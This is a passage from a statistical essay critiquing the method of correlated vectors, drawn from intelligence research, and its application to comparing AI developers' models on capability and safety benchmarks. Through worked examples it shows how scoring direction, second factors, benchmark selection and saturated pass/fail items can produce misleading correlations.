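The argument also holds only if the same factor comes first within each half. If the analyst splits models on the first principal component, that component's variance within each half falls to 36% of its original value, while the variances of the other components do not change. When the first eigenvalue is less than about 2.75 times the second, a different component will come first within the halves, and the forced result may disappear. This could happen with the moderately correlated random numbers that Schönemann describes, but it is unlikely with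 capability benchmarks. In Zhu's analysis, the first eigenvalue was more than ten times the second.

### New against old, large against small

Few evaluators would split models by capability to test whether capability explains the gap, but they do compare new models with old ones and large models with small ones, which can amount to nearly the same thing. Suppose the analyst splits the models at the median of another variable that has a correlation of c with capability and is related to the benchmarks only through capability. The gap is then 1.6 × c × r. This multiple of r is smaller, but it is the same for every benchmark, so the vector correlation is still 1.

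Training compute correlates very closely with capability in some samples. The correlation was 0.97 among Ren and colleagues' base models, so splitting the models at the median compute would produce gaps of about 1.55 times the loadings. Release date correlates less closely with capability. It accounted for about half of the variance in Zhu's first factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 and gaps of about 1.1 times the loadings.

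These comparisons can still be informative when gaps depart from the predicted multiple, because newer models differ from older ones in more than capability. Developers may have added safety training or tuned newer models to a benchmark that had become popular, and either change would move some gaps away from that multiple. A high vector correlation is uninformative, because the analyst could have expected one from the choice of groups alone.

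A comparison of two developers is less exposed to this objection, because the models are grouped by who built them rather than by GPQA score, and a company's models usually range from small and cheap to large and expensive. But the choice of models can bring the problem back. If an evaluator compares one company's flagship models with another's small open-weight models, the grouping is close to a split by capability.

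### Dolan and Lubke's reply

Conor Dolan rejected Schönemann's argument in 1997, and Dolan and Lubke replied at greater length in *Viewing Spearman's hypothesis from the perspective of multigroup PCA* (2001). They examined a theorem that Schönemann published in 1989 and concluded that it doesn't make large positive vector correlations mathematically necessary.

Dolan and Lubke point out that the theorem includes a model in which a positive result is only one possibility. In multigroup principal component analysis, the groups have the same components, and the gaps between them are the sum of their differences along each component. The gaps are proportional to the first component's loadings if the groups differ only on that component, but they can follow almost any pattern if the groups differ on others. Dolan and Lubke therefore consider the model a workable way to investigate whether two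 groups differ mainly in g. That claim is not a tautology, because the data can count against it.

The reply depends on taking loadings within the groups, as Jensen required, because only those loadings are free of information about the groups' means.

Turkheimer (1997), in *The search for a psychometric left*, reached a similar view on this point in a commentary on Schönemann's paper, though he found the case as a whole compelling. He pointed out that one of Schönemann's derivations depends on dividing people into high and low scorers, and that Black and white Americans are not groups of that kind. He wrote that it is trivially possible to form two groups whose gaps are orthogonal to the general factor, meaning that the products of loading and gap add up to zero. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with gaps of −0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give products of −0.40, −0.14, 0.24 and 0.30,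 and a vector correlation of −0.98.

Turkheimer also described a case in which a statistical model of a group difference gave an unwelcome result. He and his colleagues were using a questionnaire on obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and Black students scored almost a standard deviation higher than white students on several of its scales. On the compulsive washing scale, a model with equal loadings in both groups fitted about as well as one with separate loadings. But the fit became clearly worse when they also required equal thresholds, the counterpart of intercepts for single items. The team concluded that a difference in the underlying traits could not account for the difference in washing scores, a result that the procedure had not guaranteed.

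Dolan and Lubke called the vector correlation a suboptimal test on the basis of other studies, and recommended fitting explicit models instead. They treated Schönemann's simulations as evidence about its specificity, that is, how often it comes out positive when the model behind it is wrong. Wicherts cites Dolan's 1997 and 2001 papers for the point that the method can give true negatives as well as true positives, but likewise judges it weak at both.

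The tautology charge is therefore wrong about Jensen's procedure as he wrote it, provided the groups were not formed by score. It is right when the loadings come from a pooled sample with large gaps, or when the groups are roughly high and low scorers. In the second case, using within-group loadings doesn't fix the problem. Both conditions are more common in AI evaluation than in the human research that Schönemann criticised. Few developers have enough models to compute within-group loadings, so analysts are tempted to pool, and the most natural comparisons are between model generations or sizes, which come close to comparing high and low scorers.

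### Scoring direction

Safety benchmarks often lack the obvious scoring direction of mental tests, where more correct answers mean a higher score. Developers may report the share of attacks that succeed or the share that fail, and this choice can change the vector correlation even when the models behave the same.

Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The vector correlation is −1. Now score the last two the other way round. Each benchmark's loading and gap both change sign:

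| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Vector correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| Loading, last two reversed | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | |
| Gap, last two reversed | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.97 |

On a graph of gaps against loadings, the reversal moves two of the points to the opposite corner. The points then form two distant clusters, so a line through them slopes steeply upwards, and the order within each cluster hardly matters. The scoring directions of four benchmarks can be set in eight different ways, if reversing all four at once doesn't count as a change. One of these gives a correlation of −1, and the other seven give correlations between 0.84 and 0.97.

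If most gaps had the opposite sign to their loadings, reversing the scoring of some benchmarks would tend to produce a strong negative correlation, which would also be an artefact.

The OpenAI comparison shows how easily this could happen with real data. Wang and colleagues reversed two of the original scores so that higher always meant safer: the attack success rate on InjecAgent and the harmful-task score on AgentHarm. Leaving one or both in their original direction gives these results:

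| Scores in their original direction | Vector correlation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.63 |
| AgentHarm only | 0.46 |
| InjecAgent only | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.82 |

An analyst who copied InjecAgent's attack success rate into the table without reversing it would get a correlation of 0.98, which is statistically significant even with only four benchmarks.

The scoring direction is especially hard to choose for tests of refusal and over-refusal, such as HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. One analyst might score both so that higher means better by the benchmark's own standard, while another might score both so that higher means more refusals, the behaviour they have in common. Either choice is defensible, but a company whose models refuse a lot will have gaps of opposite sign on the two kinds of test under the first rule and of the same sign under the second. If the two kinds of test also have loadings of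 opposite sign under the first rule, the points will form two clusters in opposite corners, and the vector correlation will be high almost regardless of how the points are arranged within each cluster.

Scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer is a sensible rule, and an analyst should adopt it before looking at any gaps. But the scoring direction can still force a positive result. WMDP, for example, has a correlation of −0.89 with capability when knowing less about hazardous topics counts as safer. Adding it to a set of benchmarks with positive loadings puts one point far from the rest, and that point alone can determine the result.

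Reversing the factor is a separate error. The overall sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and software may return either version. In freerangestats.info's *Principal components and penguins* (2021), a component summarises the body size of penguins. Reordering the same data reversed the index, so that the smallest penguin had the highest score. In the method of correlated vectors, a reversal changes the sign of every loading but leaves the gaps unchanged, so a vector correlation of 0.63 becomes −0.63. The analyst can easily correct this by checking that ordinary capability benchmarks have positive loadings and reversing the component if they don't.

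Measuring agreement with Jensen's congruence coefficient is one way to keep the scoring direction of individual benchmarks from affecting the result. The coefficient works like a correlation but uses distances from zero instead of from the average. Reversing a benchmark changes the sign of both its loading and its gap, so their product and the coefficient stay the same. The coefficient also suits the strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the points lie on a line through the origin.

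The drawback of the congruence coefficient is that two lists of positive numbers nearly always score high, which also makes Jensen's check on the loadings easy to pass. In the four-benchmark example, the coefficient is 0.72 / √(1.26 × 0.54) = 0.87, although the vector correlation is −1. Two lists with the same averages and spreads but no correlation would give 0.93. A congruence of 0.9 between loadings and gaps could therefore arise just because one group is ahead on most benchmarks.

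The ratio of gap to loading, which showed that the OpenAI result was weak, doesn't depend on the scoring direction either, and it is more informative. A pure capability gap would give a single ratio, but the ratios here vary widely: 0.29, 0.50, 0.80 and 1.25.

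## False positives and false negatives when a gap has several sources

An analyst can follow all of Jensen's rules, score every benchmark in a sensible direction and still get the wrong answer if the two groups of models differ in anything besides general capability. The gap on each benchmark is then a sum:

gap = general loading × general difference + second loading × second difference + shift

The general difference is group A's lead on the general capability factor. The second factor is another trait that affects several benchmarks, such as how closely a model follows instructions, and each benchmark has its own loading on it. The shift affects only one benchmark and could come from a grader that misreads one company's answer format. The last two terms together are the remainder from the one-factor model.

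The vector correlation is positive when the general loadings and the gaps have a positive covariance across benchmarks. Replacing the gap with its three parts gives:

covariance = general difference × variance of the general loadings + second difference × covariance of the two lists of loadings + covariance of the general loadings with the shifts

The method uses only the total. A positive total could come from any one of the three terms, or from large terms that partly cancel. Testing more models gives a more precise estimate of the total but doesn't separate its parts. For any list of gaps and any assumed general difference, some set of shifts satisfies the first equation exactly. Separating the parts therefore requires limits on the shifts, which tests of measurement invariance provide.

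### A capability effect where there is none

Suppose that two groups of models are equal in general capability and one unit apart on a second factor, with no shifts. Each gap then equals the benchmark's second loading:

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loading | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second loading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

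The vector correlation is 0.98, although general capability contributes nothing to any of the gaps. It is high because the benchmarks that depend most on general capability also depend most on the second factor.

The general loadings in the table are true values, which an analyst cannot observe. Loadings estimated from data would blend the two factors. If the factors are uncorrelated within the groups, the first factor extracted from these six benchmarks has loadings of 0.94, 0.86, 0.72, 0.53, 0.40 and 0.26, and the vector correlation rises to 0.99. The analyst would also find that one group leads by half a unit on this supposedly general factor. The analyst could hardly detect the problem from the model's fit, because the single factor reproduces every correlation between the benchmarks to within 0.02.

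Instruction-following could act this way. A long task needs more general capability than a short one and gives a model more chances to fail to follow an instruction. Benchmarks made of long tasks might therefore load highly on both factors. If one company put more effort into training its models to follow instructions, its lead would be largest on those benchmarks, just as it would be if its models had more general capability.

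A developer's refusal training can have the same effect, even though it mostly affects benchmarks with low capability loadings. Ren and colleagues' correlations between benchmark scores and capability among chat models can serve as loadings. They were around 0.8 for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and the BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, but between −0.28 and −0.43 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models that score the same on the first three benchmarks, but A gives its models less refusal training. If A's models therefore score one standard deviation lower on resistance to each kind of jailbreak, the vector correlation is above 0.99.

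The equal scores on ETHICS contradict the explanation that company A's models are easier to jailbreak because they are more capable, since a more capable group should score higher there. An analyst who relies on the correlation might still accept that explanation, because a correlation doesn't depend on whether the line through the points passes through zero.

Some evidence suggests that refusal varies separately from capability. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), a model's parameter count had no effect on how often it refused prompts about content from different countries. Llama 8B was the most inclined to refuse outright, while OLMo 7B, nearly the same size, was the most inclined to comply. The paper plausibly attributes such differences to developers' safety methods. However, parameter count is only a rough measure of capability.

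Wang and colleagues measured capability more directly. Even among the more capable models in their larger panel, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, and scores for resisting jailbreaks ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Something other than their measure of capability must explain most of that spread.

### A capability difference that the method misses

This example keeps the same general loadings, but the second loadings are higher where the general ones are lower. Group A now leads by one unit on the general factor in every row of gaps, and only its lead on the second factor changes between rows.

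| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Vector correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loading | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Second loading | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Gap, second lead of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +1 |
| Gap, second lead of 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |
| Gap, second lead of 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −1 |

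When the two leads are equal, every gap is 0.8, so the correlation between the gaps and the loadings is undefined because its formula divides by zero. In real data, random error would make the gaps slightly unequal, and the correlation could be any number between −1 and 1. Yet the general factor accounts for 0.55 of the average gap of 0.8, or 69%.

In the last row, the vector correlation is −1 even though the general factor still accounts for 59% of the average gap. One could fairly say that these gaps are mainly due to general capability, which is the weak form of Spearman's hypothesis.

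Estimating the loadings doesn't solve the problem. If the two factors are again uncorrelated within the groups, the loadings on the first extracted factor fall evenly from 0.75 to 0.46. They are in the same order as before, and equal gaps are still uncorrelated with them.

A company could easily produce this pattern by building more capable models and also training them harder to refuse. The greater capability would put its models ahead on benchmarks like ETHICS, and the refusal training would do the same on HarmBench. If the two leads were similar in size, an analyst might wrongly report that capability has nothing to do with the company's safety scores.

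### Dependence on the choice of tests

Ashton and Lee (2005), in *Problems with the method of correlated vectors*, describe both kinds of error in research on human intelligence. In its general form, the method correlates tests' g loadings with the same tests' correlations with an outside variable, which is group membership when two groups are compared. Ashton and Lee show that the vector correlation can be zero even when the variable is strongly related to g, if the variable is also related to other abilities.

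They also point out that a test's g loading depends heavily on which other tests the analyst includes in the battery. A biased selection of tests can therefore create a spurious correlation between loadings and gaps.

An invented battery of six safety benchmarks shows how far this can go. Some test refusal and others test moral knowledge. Benchmarks of the same kind have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and benchmarks of different kinds have a correlation of 0.3. Company A's models lead by half a standard deviation on every refusal benchmark and are level on every knowledge benchmark. The loadings come from the first principal component:

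| Refusal benchmarks | Knowledge benchmarks | Loading, refusal | Loading, knowledge | Vector correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.59 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.80 | −1 |

Every row has the same models and gaps. The component is weighted towards whichever kind of benchmark is more numerous, so the analyst's choice of benchmarks determines whether the company's lead seems to follow the general factor.

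Jensen's answer was to use a balanced selection of tests covering many abilities. This is sound advice but hard to follow for AI safety, because safety benchmarks have no equivalent of psychologists' long-standing, though disputed, lists of the main mental abilities. The labels on existing benchmarks are also a poor guide to which of them rank models alike.

The same difficulty affects capability benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, each benchmark has one weight on the general component and another on the second component, Claudiness. The products of the two weights add up to zero across the full set of benchmarks, but may not across the few that an analyst chooses. A comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI could then show a pattern that comes from the second component.

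Ashton and Lee accept that tests with higher g loadings will tend to relate more strongly to an outside variable when that variable is related only to g, the selection of tests is unbiased and the samples are large enough. But an analyst would already have to know that the variable is related only to g, which is what the method is supposed to test.

Even when all the conditions hold, the vector correlation can be very high although the relation to g is weak. If group A leads by only 0.1 units in general capability and in nothing else, the gaps on benchmarks with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06. The vector correlation is then 1, but the difference is too small to matter for most purposes.

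### Leaving out one benchmark

The comparison of OpenAI's six models with twelve others shows how much one benchmark can matter in real data. Leaving out each safety score in turn gives:

| Score left out | Vector correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| R-Judge specificity | 0.62 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.82 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.94 |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.87 |

OpenAI's lead seems to be largest where capability matters most if AgentHarm is included, but largest where capability matters least if it is left out. Running one more benchmark can therefore reverse the conclusion. None of these correlations is statistically significant, since with three points a correlation would have to be above 0.99.

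The loadings in this comparison are correlations with GPQA, so leaving out a safety benchmark doesn't change the loadings of the others. The vector correlation changes only because it is calculated from one fewer point. Keeping safety benchmarks out of the general factor therefore stops them from affecting other benchmarks' loadings, but they can still affect the vector correlation.

The sum at the start of the section helps to explain why AgentHarm matters so much. If OpenAI's lead of 1.17 standard deviations on GPQA stands for its lead in general capability, multiplying it by each loading gives the part of the gap that capability predicts:

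| Safety score | Predicted from capability | Actual gap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.57 | 0.71 | +0.14 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.48 | 1.34 | +0.86 |
| AgentHarm safety | 0.18 | −0.35 | −0.53 |

This division is rough because the loadings come from all eighteen models together. Still, capability predicts the two R-Judge gaps fairly well and the other two poorly. OpenAI's models are much better than predicted at resisting instructions planted in data, and much worse than predicted at avoiding harmful tasks.

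These remainders could come from two separate shifts, or from a second factor on which InjecAgent and AgentHarm have loadings of opposite sign. There are hints of a second factor. Across nineteen models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.33 between the two benchmarks. They also gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the benchmarks and asked whether each one tests blocking harm or recognising risk. All seven put AgentHarm under blocking harm and R-Judge under recognising risk, and six also put InjecAgent under recognising risk.

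Sorted that way, the comparison has three scores of one kind and one of the other, the kind of unbalanced selection Ashton and Lee warned about. The sorting is not fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues wrote the two definitions after seeing their results.

If there is a second factor, it is probably not a general readiness to refuse. Wang and colleagues also ran XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Across seventeen models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and how often a model wrongly refused those requests was −0.01 after adjustment for capability. However, seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

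### High correlations on unsuitable data

Worked examples like these show that the method can give wrong answers, but not whether it would usually reveal a problem. Lubke, Dolan and Kelderman (2001) examined this in *Investigating Group Differences on Cognitive Tests Using Spearman's Hypothesis* by constructing tables of variances and covariances with known violations of the method's assumptions. In some there was no true general factor (g), in some g was not the main source of the group differences, and in some both were true.

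The method proved "quite insensitive" to every type of violation the researchers tried. They specified the tables for whole populations instead of drawing samples, so small samples can't explain the failure. They also chose which violations to build in, so the study doesn't show how common such violations are in practice.

Dolan and colleagues found two cases in published research. In 1997, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier analysed eight tests taken by 1,909 applicants for manual jobs at the Dutch railways. They compared native Dutch applicants with four groups of immigrants and found vector correlations of 0.42 for Surinamese applicants, 0.71 for Antilleans, and 0.87 for both North Africans and Turks. They concluded that g was the main source of the differences. In 1994, Lynn and Owen analysed ten tests taken by about 3,200 South African secondary school pupils. They reported a vector correlation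 of 0.62 for the difference between Black and white pupils, and considered Spearman's hypothesis strongly supported.

Dolan and colleagues checked whether the tests measured the same abilities in the same way in each group. In the Dutch data, a model with equal loadings in all five groups fitted tolerably, with an RMSEA of 0.065. When they also required equal intercepts, the RMSEA rose to 0.140, far above the usual limits. The gaps therefore included shifts, meaning that applicants with the same underlying abilities had different expected scores on some tests depending on their group.

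Jensen's check could not have revealed this problem because it compares only loadings, which were similar. The vector correlations of 0.87 did not reveal it either.

The South African data fitted worse. The loadings had a different and less interpretable pattern among the Black pupils, which Lynn and Owen attributed to the pupils' limited command of the test language. Measurement invariance failed with those pupils included, and also when Dolan and colleagues compared only the white and Indian pupils. Lynn and Owen had accepted that the tests were probably biased, but thought this did not matter for the correlation between loadings and gaps.

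Language bias could produce the correlation. Applicants who are still learning the language of the tests will lose the most points on verbal tests, whatever their general ability. If the verbal tests also have the highest g loadings, the vector correlation will be positive.

An AI benchmark's scoring rule can also shift the gap between groups of models. On InjecAgent, the share of usable outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models. OpenAI's six models lead the twelve others by 26 percentage points if unusable outputs count as successful attacks, and by 18 points if they count as safe. The outputs are the same either way, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from the scoring rule.

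Dolan and colleagues argued that without measurement invariance, nobody can tell what part, if any, g played in these differences. Their reanalysis therefore removes the support for Spearman's hypothesis in these two data sets, but it doesn't show that g had no role, and they warned against extending the result to other groups. They also criticized the method because researchers treat any vector correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 as support, a range so wide that the test can hardly fail.

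### Whether combining studies helps

Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek (2018) defend the method in *Analysing Group Differences in Intelligence Using the Psychometric Meta-Analytic Method*, a reply to Wicherts. They argue that critics attack a straw man by judging the method on single correlations. In their version, researchers combine the results of many studies and correct them for sampling error, unreliable loadings, unreliable gaps, a narrow range of loadings and an imperfect measure of g.

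This defence is partly sound, because a single vector correlation is very imprecise and combining many gives a more precise estimate. A single study that used twelve tests and found a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. If fifty independent studies of that size found an average correlation of 0.6, the interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.66.

Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek also cite the many negative correlations in the literature. These count against Schönemann's claim that positive results are automatic, but a second factor can produce a spurious correlation of either sign. In the first example above, reversing the groups' positions on the second factor would change the vector correlation from 0.98 to −0.98, and the groups would still be equal in general capability.

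Combining studies removes only errors that differ from one study to the next. If fifty studies all compared groups like those in the first example, the average would be close to 0.98, with a very narrow interval, but still wrong. Pooling could help if the second differences varied at random, favouring group A in some studies and group B in others, but that is unlikely when the studies use the same tests or compare similar groups.

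Supporters of the method have themselves described a shared influence of this kind. Te Nijenhuis, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Spearman's hypothesis tested comparing Korean young adults with various other groups*, discuss studies that use the Wechsler intelligence tests, which contain verbal tests and performance tests such as shape puzzles. The verbal tests have higher g loadings on average, and most of the groups that researchers compare also differ more on them, so the vector correlation is strongly positive. In a few comparisons the groups differed more on the performance tests, and Spearman's hypothesis failed.

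Te Nijenhuis and colleagues explain the failures by the unusual profile. By the same reasoning, the usual profile could explain many of the successes, because a difference in verbal ability alone would produce a positive correlation on these tests. They report that separate analyses of the verbal and performance tests in the unusual studies confirmed the hypothesis in 25 of 44 comparisons, or 57%. If any positive correlation counted as confirmation, chance alone would give about 22 confirmations.

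Correcting for unreliability or a narrow range usually makes the correlation larger, so it can also make a wrong answer look stronger. Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek say that one observed correlation of −0.39 might easily become −0.60 after correction. Increasing Jensen's 0.63 by the same proportion would give 0.97, which looks like near-perfect support for the strong form. The increase is justified only if measurement error kept the correlation low. If a second factor or a set of shifts produced the 0.63, the correction magnifies their effect.

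Wicherts made a related objection in a conference abstract reproduced in *Correlated vectors* (2015). He argued that when tests have different loadings in the two groups, the corrected estimate goes up, although unequal loadings contradict Spearman's hypothesis. This would happen, for example, if researchers estimated the loadings' reliability by correlating the two groups' loadings, because the correction would then treat a real difference between the groups as random error. An observed vector correlation of 0.5 would become 0.53 if the two sets of loadings correlated at 0.9, but 0.71 if they correlated at only 0.5. In his later paper, Wicherts noted that nobody had formally studied the technical details of the meta-analytic version.

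Combining studies would probably help even less for AI models, because evaluators use many of the same benchmarks and compare the same few developers. If ten studies all compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on HarmBench and ETHICS, they would mostly measure the same difference in refusal training ten times.

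## What goes wrong with pass/fail items and saturated benchmarks

An analyst with too few benchmarks can get a much larger sample by running the method on individual test items. HarmBench alone has about 400 requests that a model either refuses or answers. The threshold for a statistically significant vector correlation would fall from 0.95 with four benchmarks to 0.10 with 398 items.

Wicherts lists twelve studies in which psychologists applied the method to the items of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. A single item has no factor loading of the usual kind, so they used the item-total correlation, the correlation across test-takers between passing the item (scored 1 or 0) and the total score. They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' pass rates, either raw or standardised.

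AI researchers also compute item-total correlations. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to find faulty questions, since the correlation should be positive if all the items measure one ability. Only the sign of the correlation matters for that purpose, but the method of correlated vectors also uses its size, which depends heavily on how many test-takers pass the item.

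### How the pass rate enters both lists

Suppose a share p of test-takers pass an item. The average score on the item is p, and its variance is p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The item-total correlation contains the square root of this variance:

item-total correlation = √(p × (1 − p)) × (passers' average total − failers' average total)

An item's correlation with the total score is highest when everyone who passes the item has a higher total than everyone who fails it. If the totals are normally distributed, the two groups' averages then differ by 1.6 standard deviations when half pass (p = 0.5) and by 2.7 when 99% pass (p = 0.99). The correlation is this difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the highest possible correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.27.

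The pass rate p also limits the gap. With two groups of equal size, the gap on an easy item is largest when all the failures are in one group, where it equals 2 × (1 − p). Standardising the gap doesn't remove this limit. The last column of the table uses the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between passing the item and belonging to the higher-scoring group.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the item | Highest item-total correlation | Largest raw gap | Largest phi |
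|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Very easy and very hard items therefore tend to have both a low "loading" and a small gap, while items of middling difficulty can have high values of both. The loadings and gaps will tend to correlate whatever the items measure. Wicherts's main conditions for this are that the item-total correlations are positive, both groups find roughly the same items hard, and the groups aren't too far apart.

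The pattern is easy to find in real items, even though the figures in the table are upper limits and real correlations could fall far enough below them to hide it. In *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023), a study of schoolchildren, the items that nearly every child passed had low item-total correlations. The limit is higher than 0.27 when most of the other items are equally easy, because the totals are then far from normally distributed. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that two items can have a high phi coefficient only if their difficulties are similar.

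### Low correlations when the hypothesis is true

Wicherts first tested the method's sensitivity, using idealised items that measure a single ability in the same way in every group. A test-taker passes an item if their ability exceeds its difficulty and fails it otherwise. Ability is the only source of the gaps, so a sensitive method should give a vector correlation close to 1. Here are five such items and two groups, with average abilities of 0 and 2:

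| Item | Difficulty | Pass rate, low group | Item-total, low group | Pass rate, high group | Item-total, high group | Gap (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| D | 1 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| E | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Item B has the highest item-total correlation in the low group and almost none in the high group, where nearly everyone passes it. The two groups' item-total correlations correlate at −0.72, although the items work identically in both groups. Jensen's rule that the loadings must be similar would wrongly suggest that the test measures different things in the two groups.

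The table also shows why the vector correlation can be low. Item-total correlations are highest for items whose difficulty matches one group's average ability, but the gap is largest for items whose difficulty falls between the two groups' averages. These peaks move further apart as the groups do, and a straight line fits the relation poorly. Plotting the item-total correlations against the gaps produces a loop, which Wicherts compares to a lasso.

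With 60 items of evenly spaced difficulty, roughly like Raven's, the vector correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.97, depending on the groups' average abilities and standard deviations and on which group's item-total correlations went into the calculation. When the groups had averages of 5 and 1 and standard deviations of 2, the vector correlation was 0.97 using one group's item-total correlations and 0.66 using the other's. When the averages were 3 and −2 and the standard deviations were 1.5 and 1, it was 0.42 using one group's and 0.05 using the other's. These are exact population values, so testing more people would not narrow the range.

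Real data show a similar pattern. Wicherts compared the lists of item-total correlations from six samples who had taken Raven's test, from Roma adults in Serbia to engineering students in South Africa. The lists correlated at up to 0.78 between samples with similar average scores, but as low as −0.49 between samples whose averages were far apart. Te Nijenhuis and co-workers had attributed such differences to sampling error. Sampling error must contribute, but the idealised items show that the lists would differ even without it.

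### Positive correlations from anxiety and personality items

If the artefact comes from pass rates, the method should give positive results even when the two groups take entirely different tests. Wicherts then tested this by comparing the six samples' Raven's scores with the answers of Dutch psychology students to 60 questions on anxiety and anger, or to 60 on personality. He converted the students' ratings to 1 or 0, as if they had passed or failed, and paired each Raven's item with the questionnaire item in the same position.

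The order of the items was essential. Raven's has five sets of twelve items, and the items get harder within each set. Wicherts arranged the questionnaire items in the same pattern, starting with the items that the most students "passed". To avoid fitting the order to the results, he split each student sample at random, using one half to rank the items and the other to run the analysis.

If he had left the questionnaire items in an arbitrary order, an easy Raven's item might have been paired with a questionnaire item that few students "passed". The gap on that pair would have been large while the Raven's item's own correlation with the total was low, and the artefact could have disappeared. When two groups take the same test, nobody has to arrange the items, because the ones that are easy for one group tend to be easy for the other. Wicherts reports that pass rates on Raven's items typically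 correlate above 0.7 between groups.

The questionnaire totals had almost no relation to ability. Their correlations with a harder version of Raven's, which some of the students had also taken, were −0.09 for anxiety and anger and −0.02 for personality. Yet the average vector correlations looked like published results:

| Comparison | Average vector correlation |
|---|---|
| Raven's with anxiety and anger items | 0.23 |
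| Raven's with personality items | 0.29 |
| Eleven published studies of Raven's items | 0.30 |

Eight of the twelve nonsensical comparisons gave correlations above 0.255, the usual threshold for significance with 60 items. Wicherts points out that this significance test is invalid for items because item statistics have different amounts of sampling error. Changing the cut-off for converting ratings into passes and failures gave similar results overall.

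Wicherts also compared the two questionnaires with each other. For the loadings, Wicherts used the item-total correlations of 2,735 Estonian pupils on Raven's, because a published study of Libyan adults had used the same ones. The vector correlation was 0.62, close to Jensen's 0.63 for American test data, although neither group of questionnaire respondents had taken an ability test.

No researcher would seriously make such a comparison, and Wicherts had to arrange the items to make it work, so the experiment doesn't show that the published conclusions were wrong. The genuine Raven's comparisons also gave somewhat higher correlations, centred on about 0.35. But they ranged from −0.18 to 0.81, which covers all the averages in the table, so you can't tell from a single result whether the groups differ on the same ability or even took the same test. Because the method doesn't detect a complete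 change of test, it is unlikely to detect a few biased items.

### Safety items that nearly every model passes

Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this artefact because developers train models to pass the kind of item these benchmarks contain. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models on four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety results. The average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the sets, and only HarmBench, at 0.67, still separated the models well.

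The three easy sets can't show a large gap even if one exists. On HarmBench, 48 closed models passed 78% of the items and 33 open-weight models passed 51%, a difference of 27 points. On a set with an average pass rate of 93%, the same closed models could lead by at most 17 points, even if the open-weight models accounted for every failure.

A constructed example shows how such items produce a spurious result. Companies A and B have equally capable models with the same refusal training, but A also runs a filter that blocks half of all unsafe answers, whatever the request. Within each company, some models have a stronger tendency to refuse than others. Every item has the same underlying correlation with that tendency, 0.6, and the items differ only in how many models pass them.

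| Pass rate, B | Pass rate, A | Raw gap, points | Gap in standard deviations | Item-total correlation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

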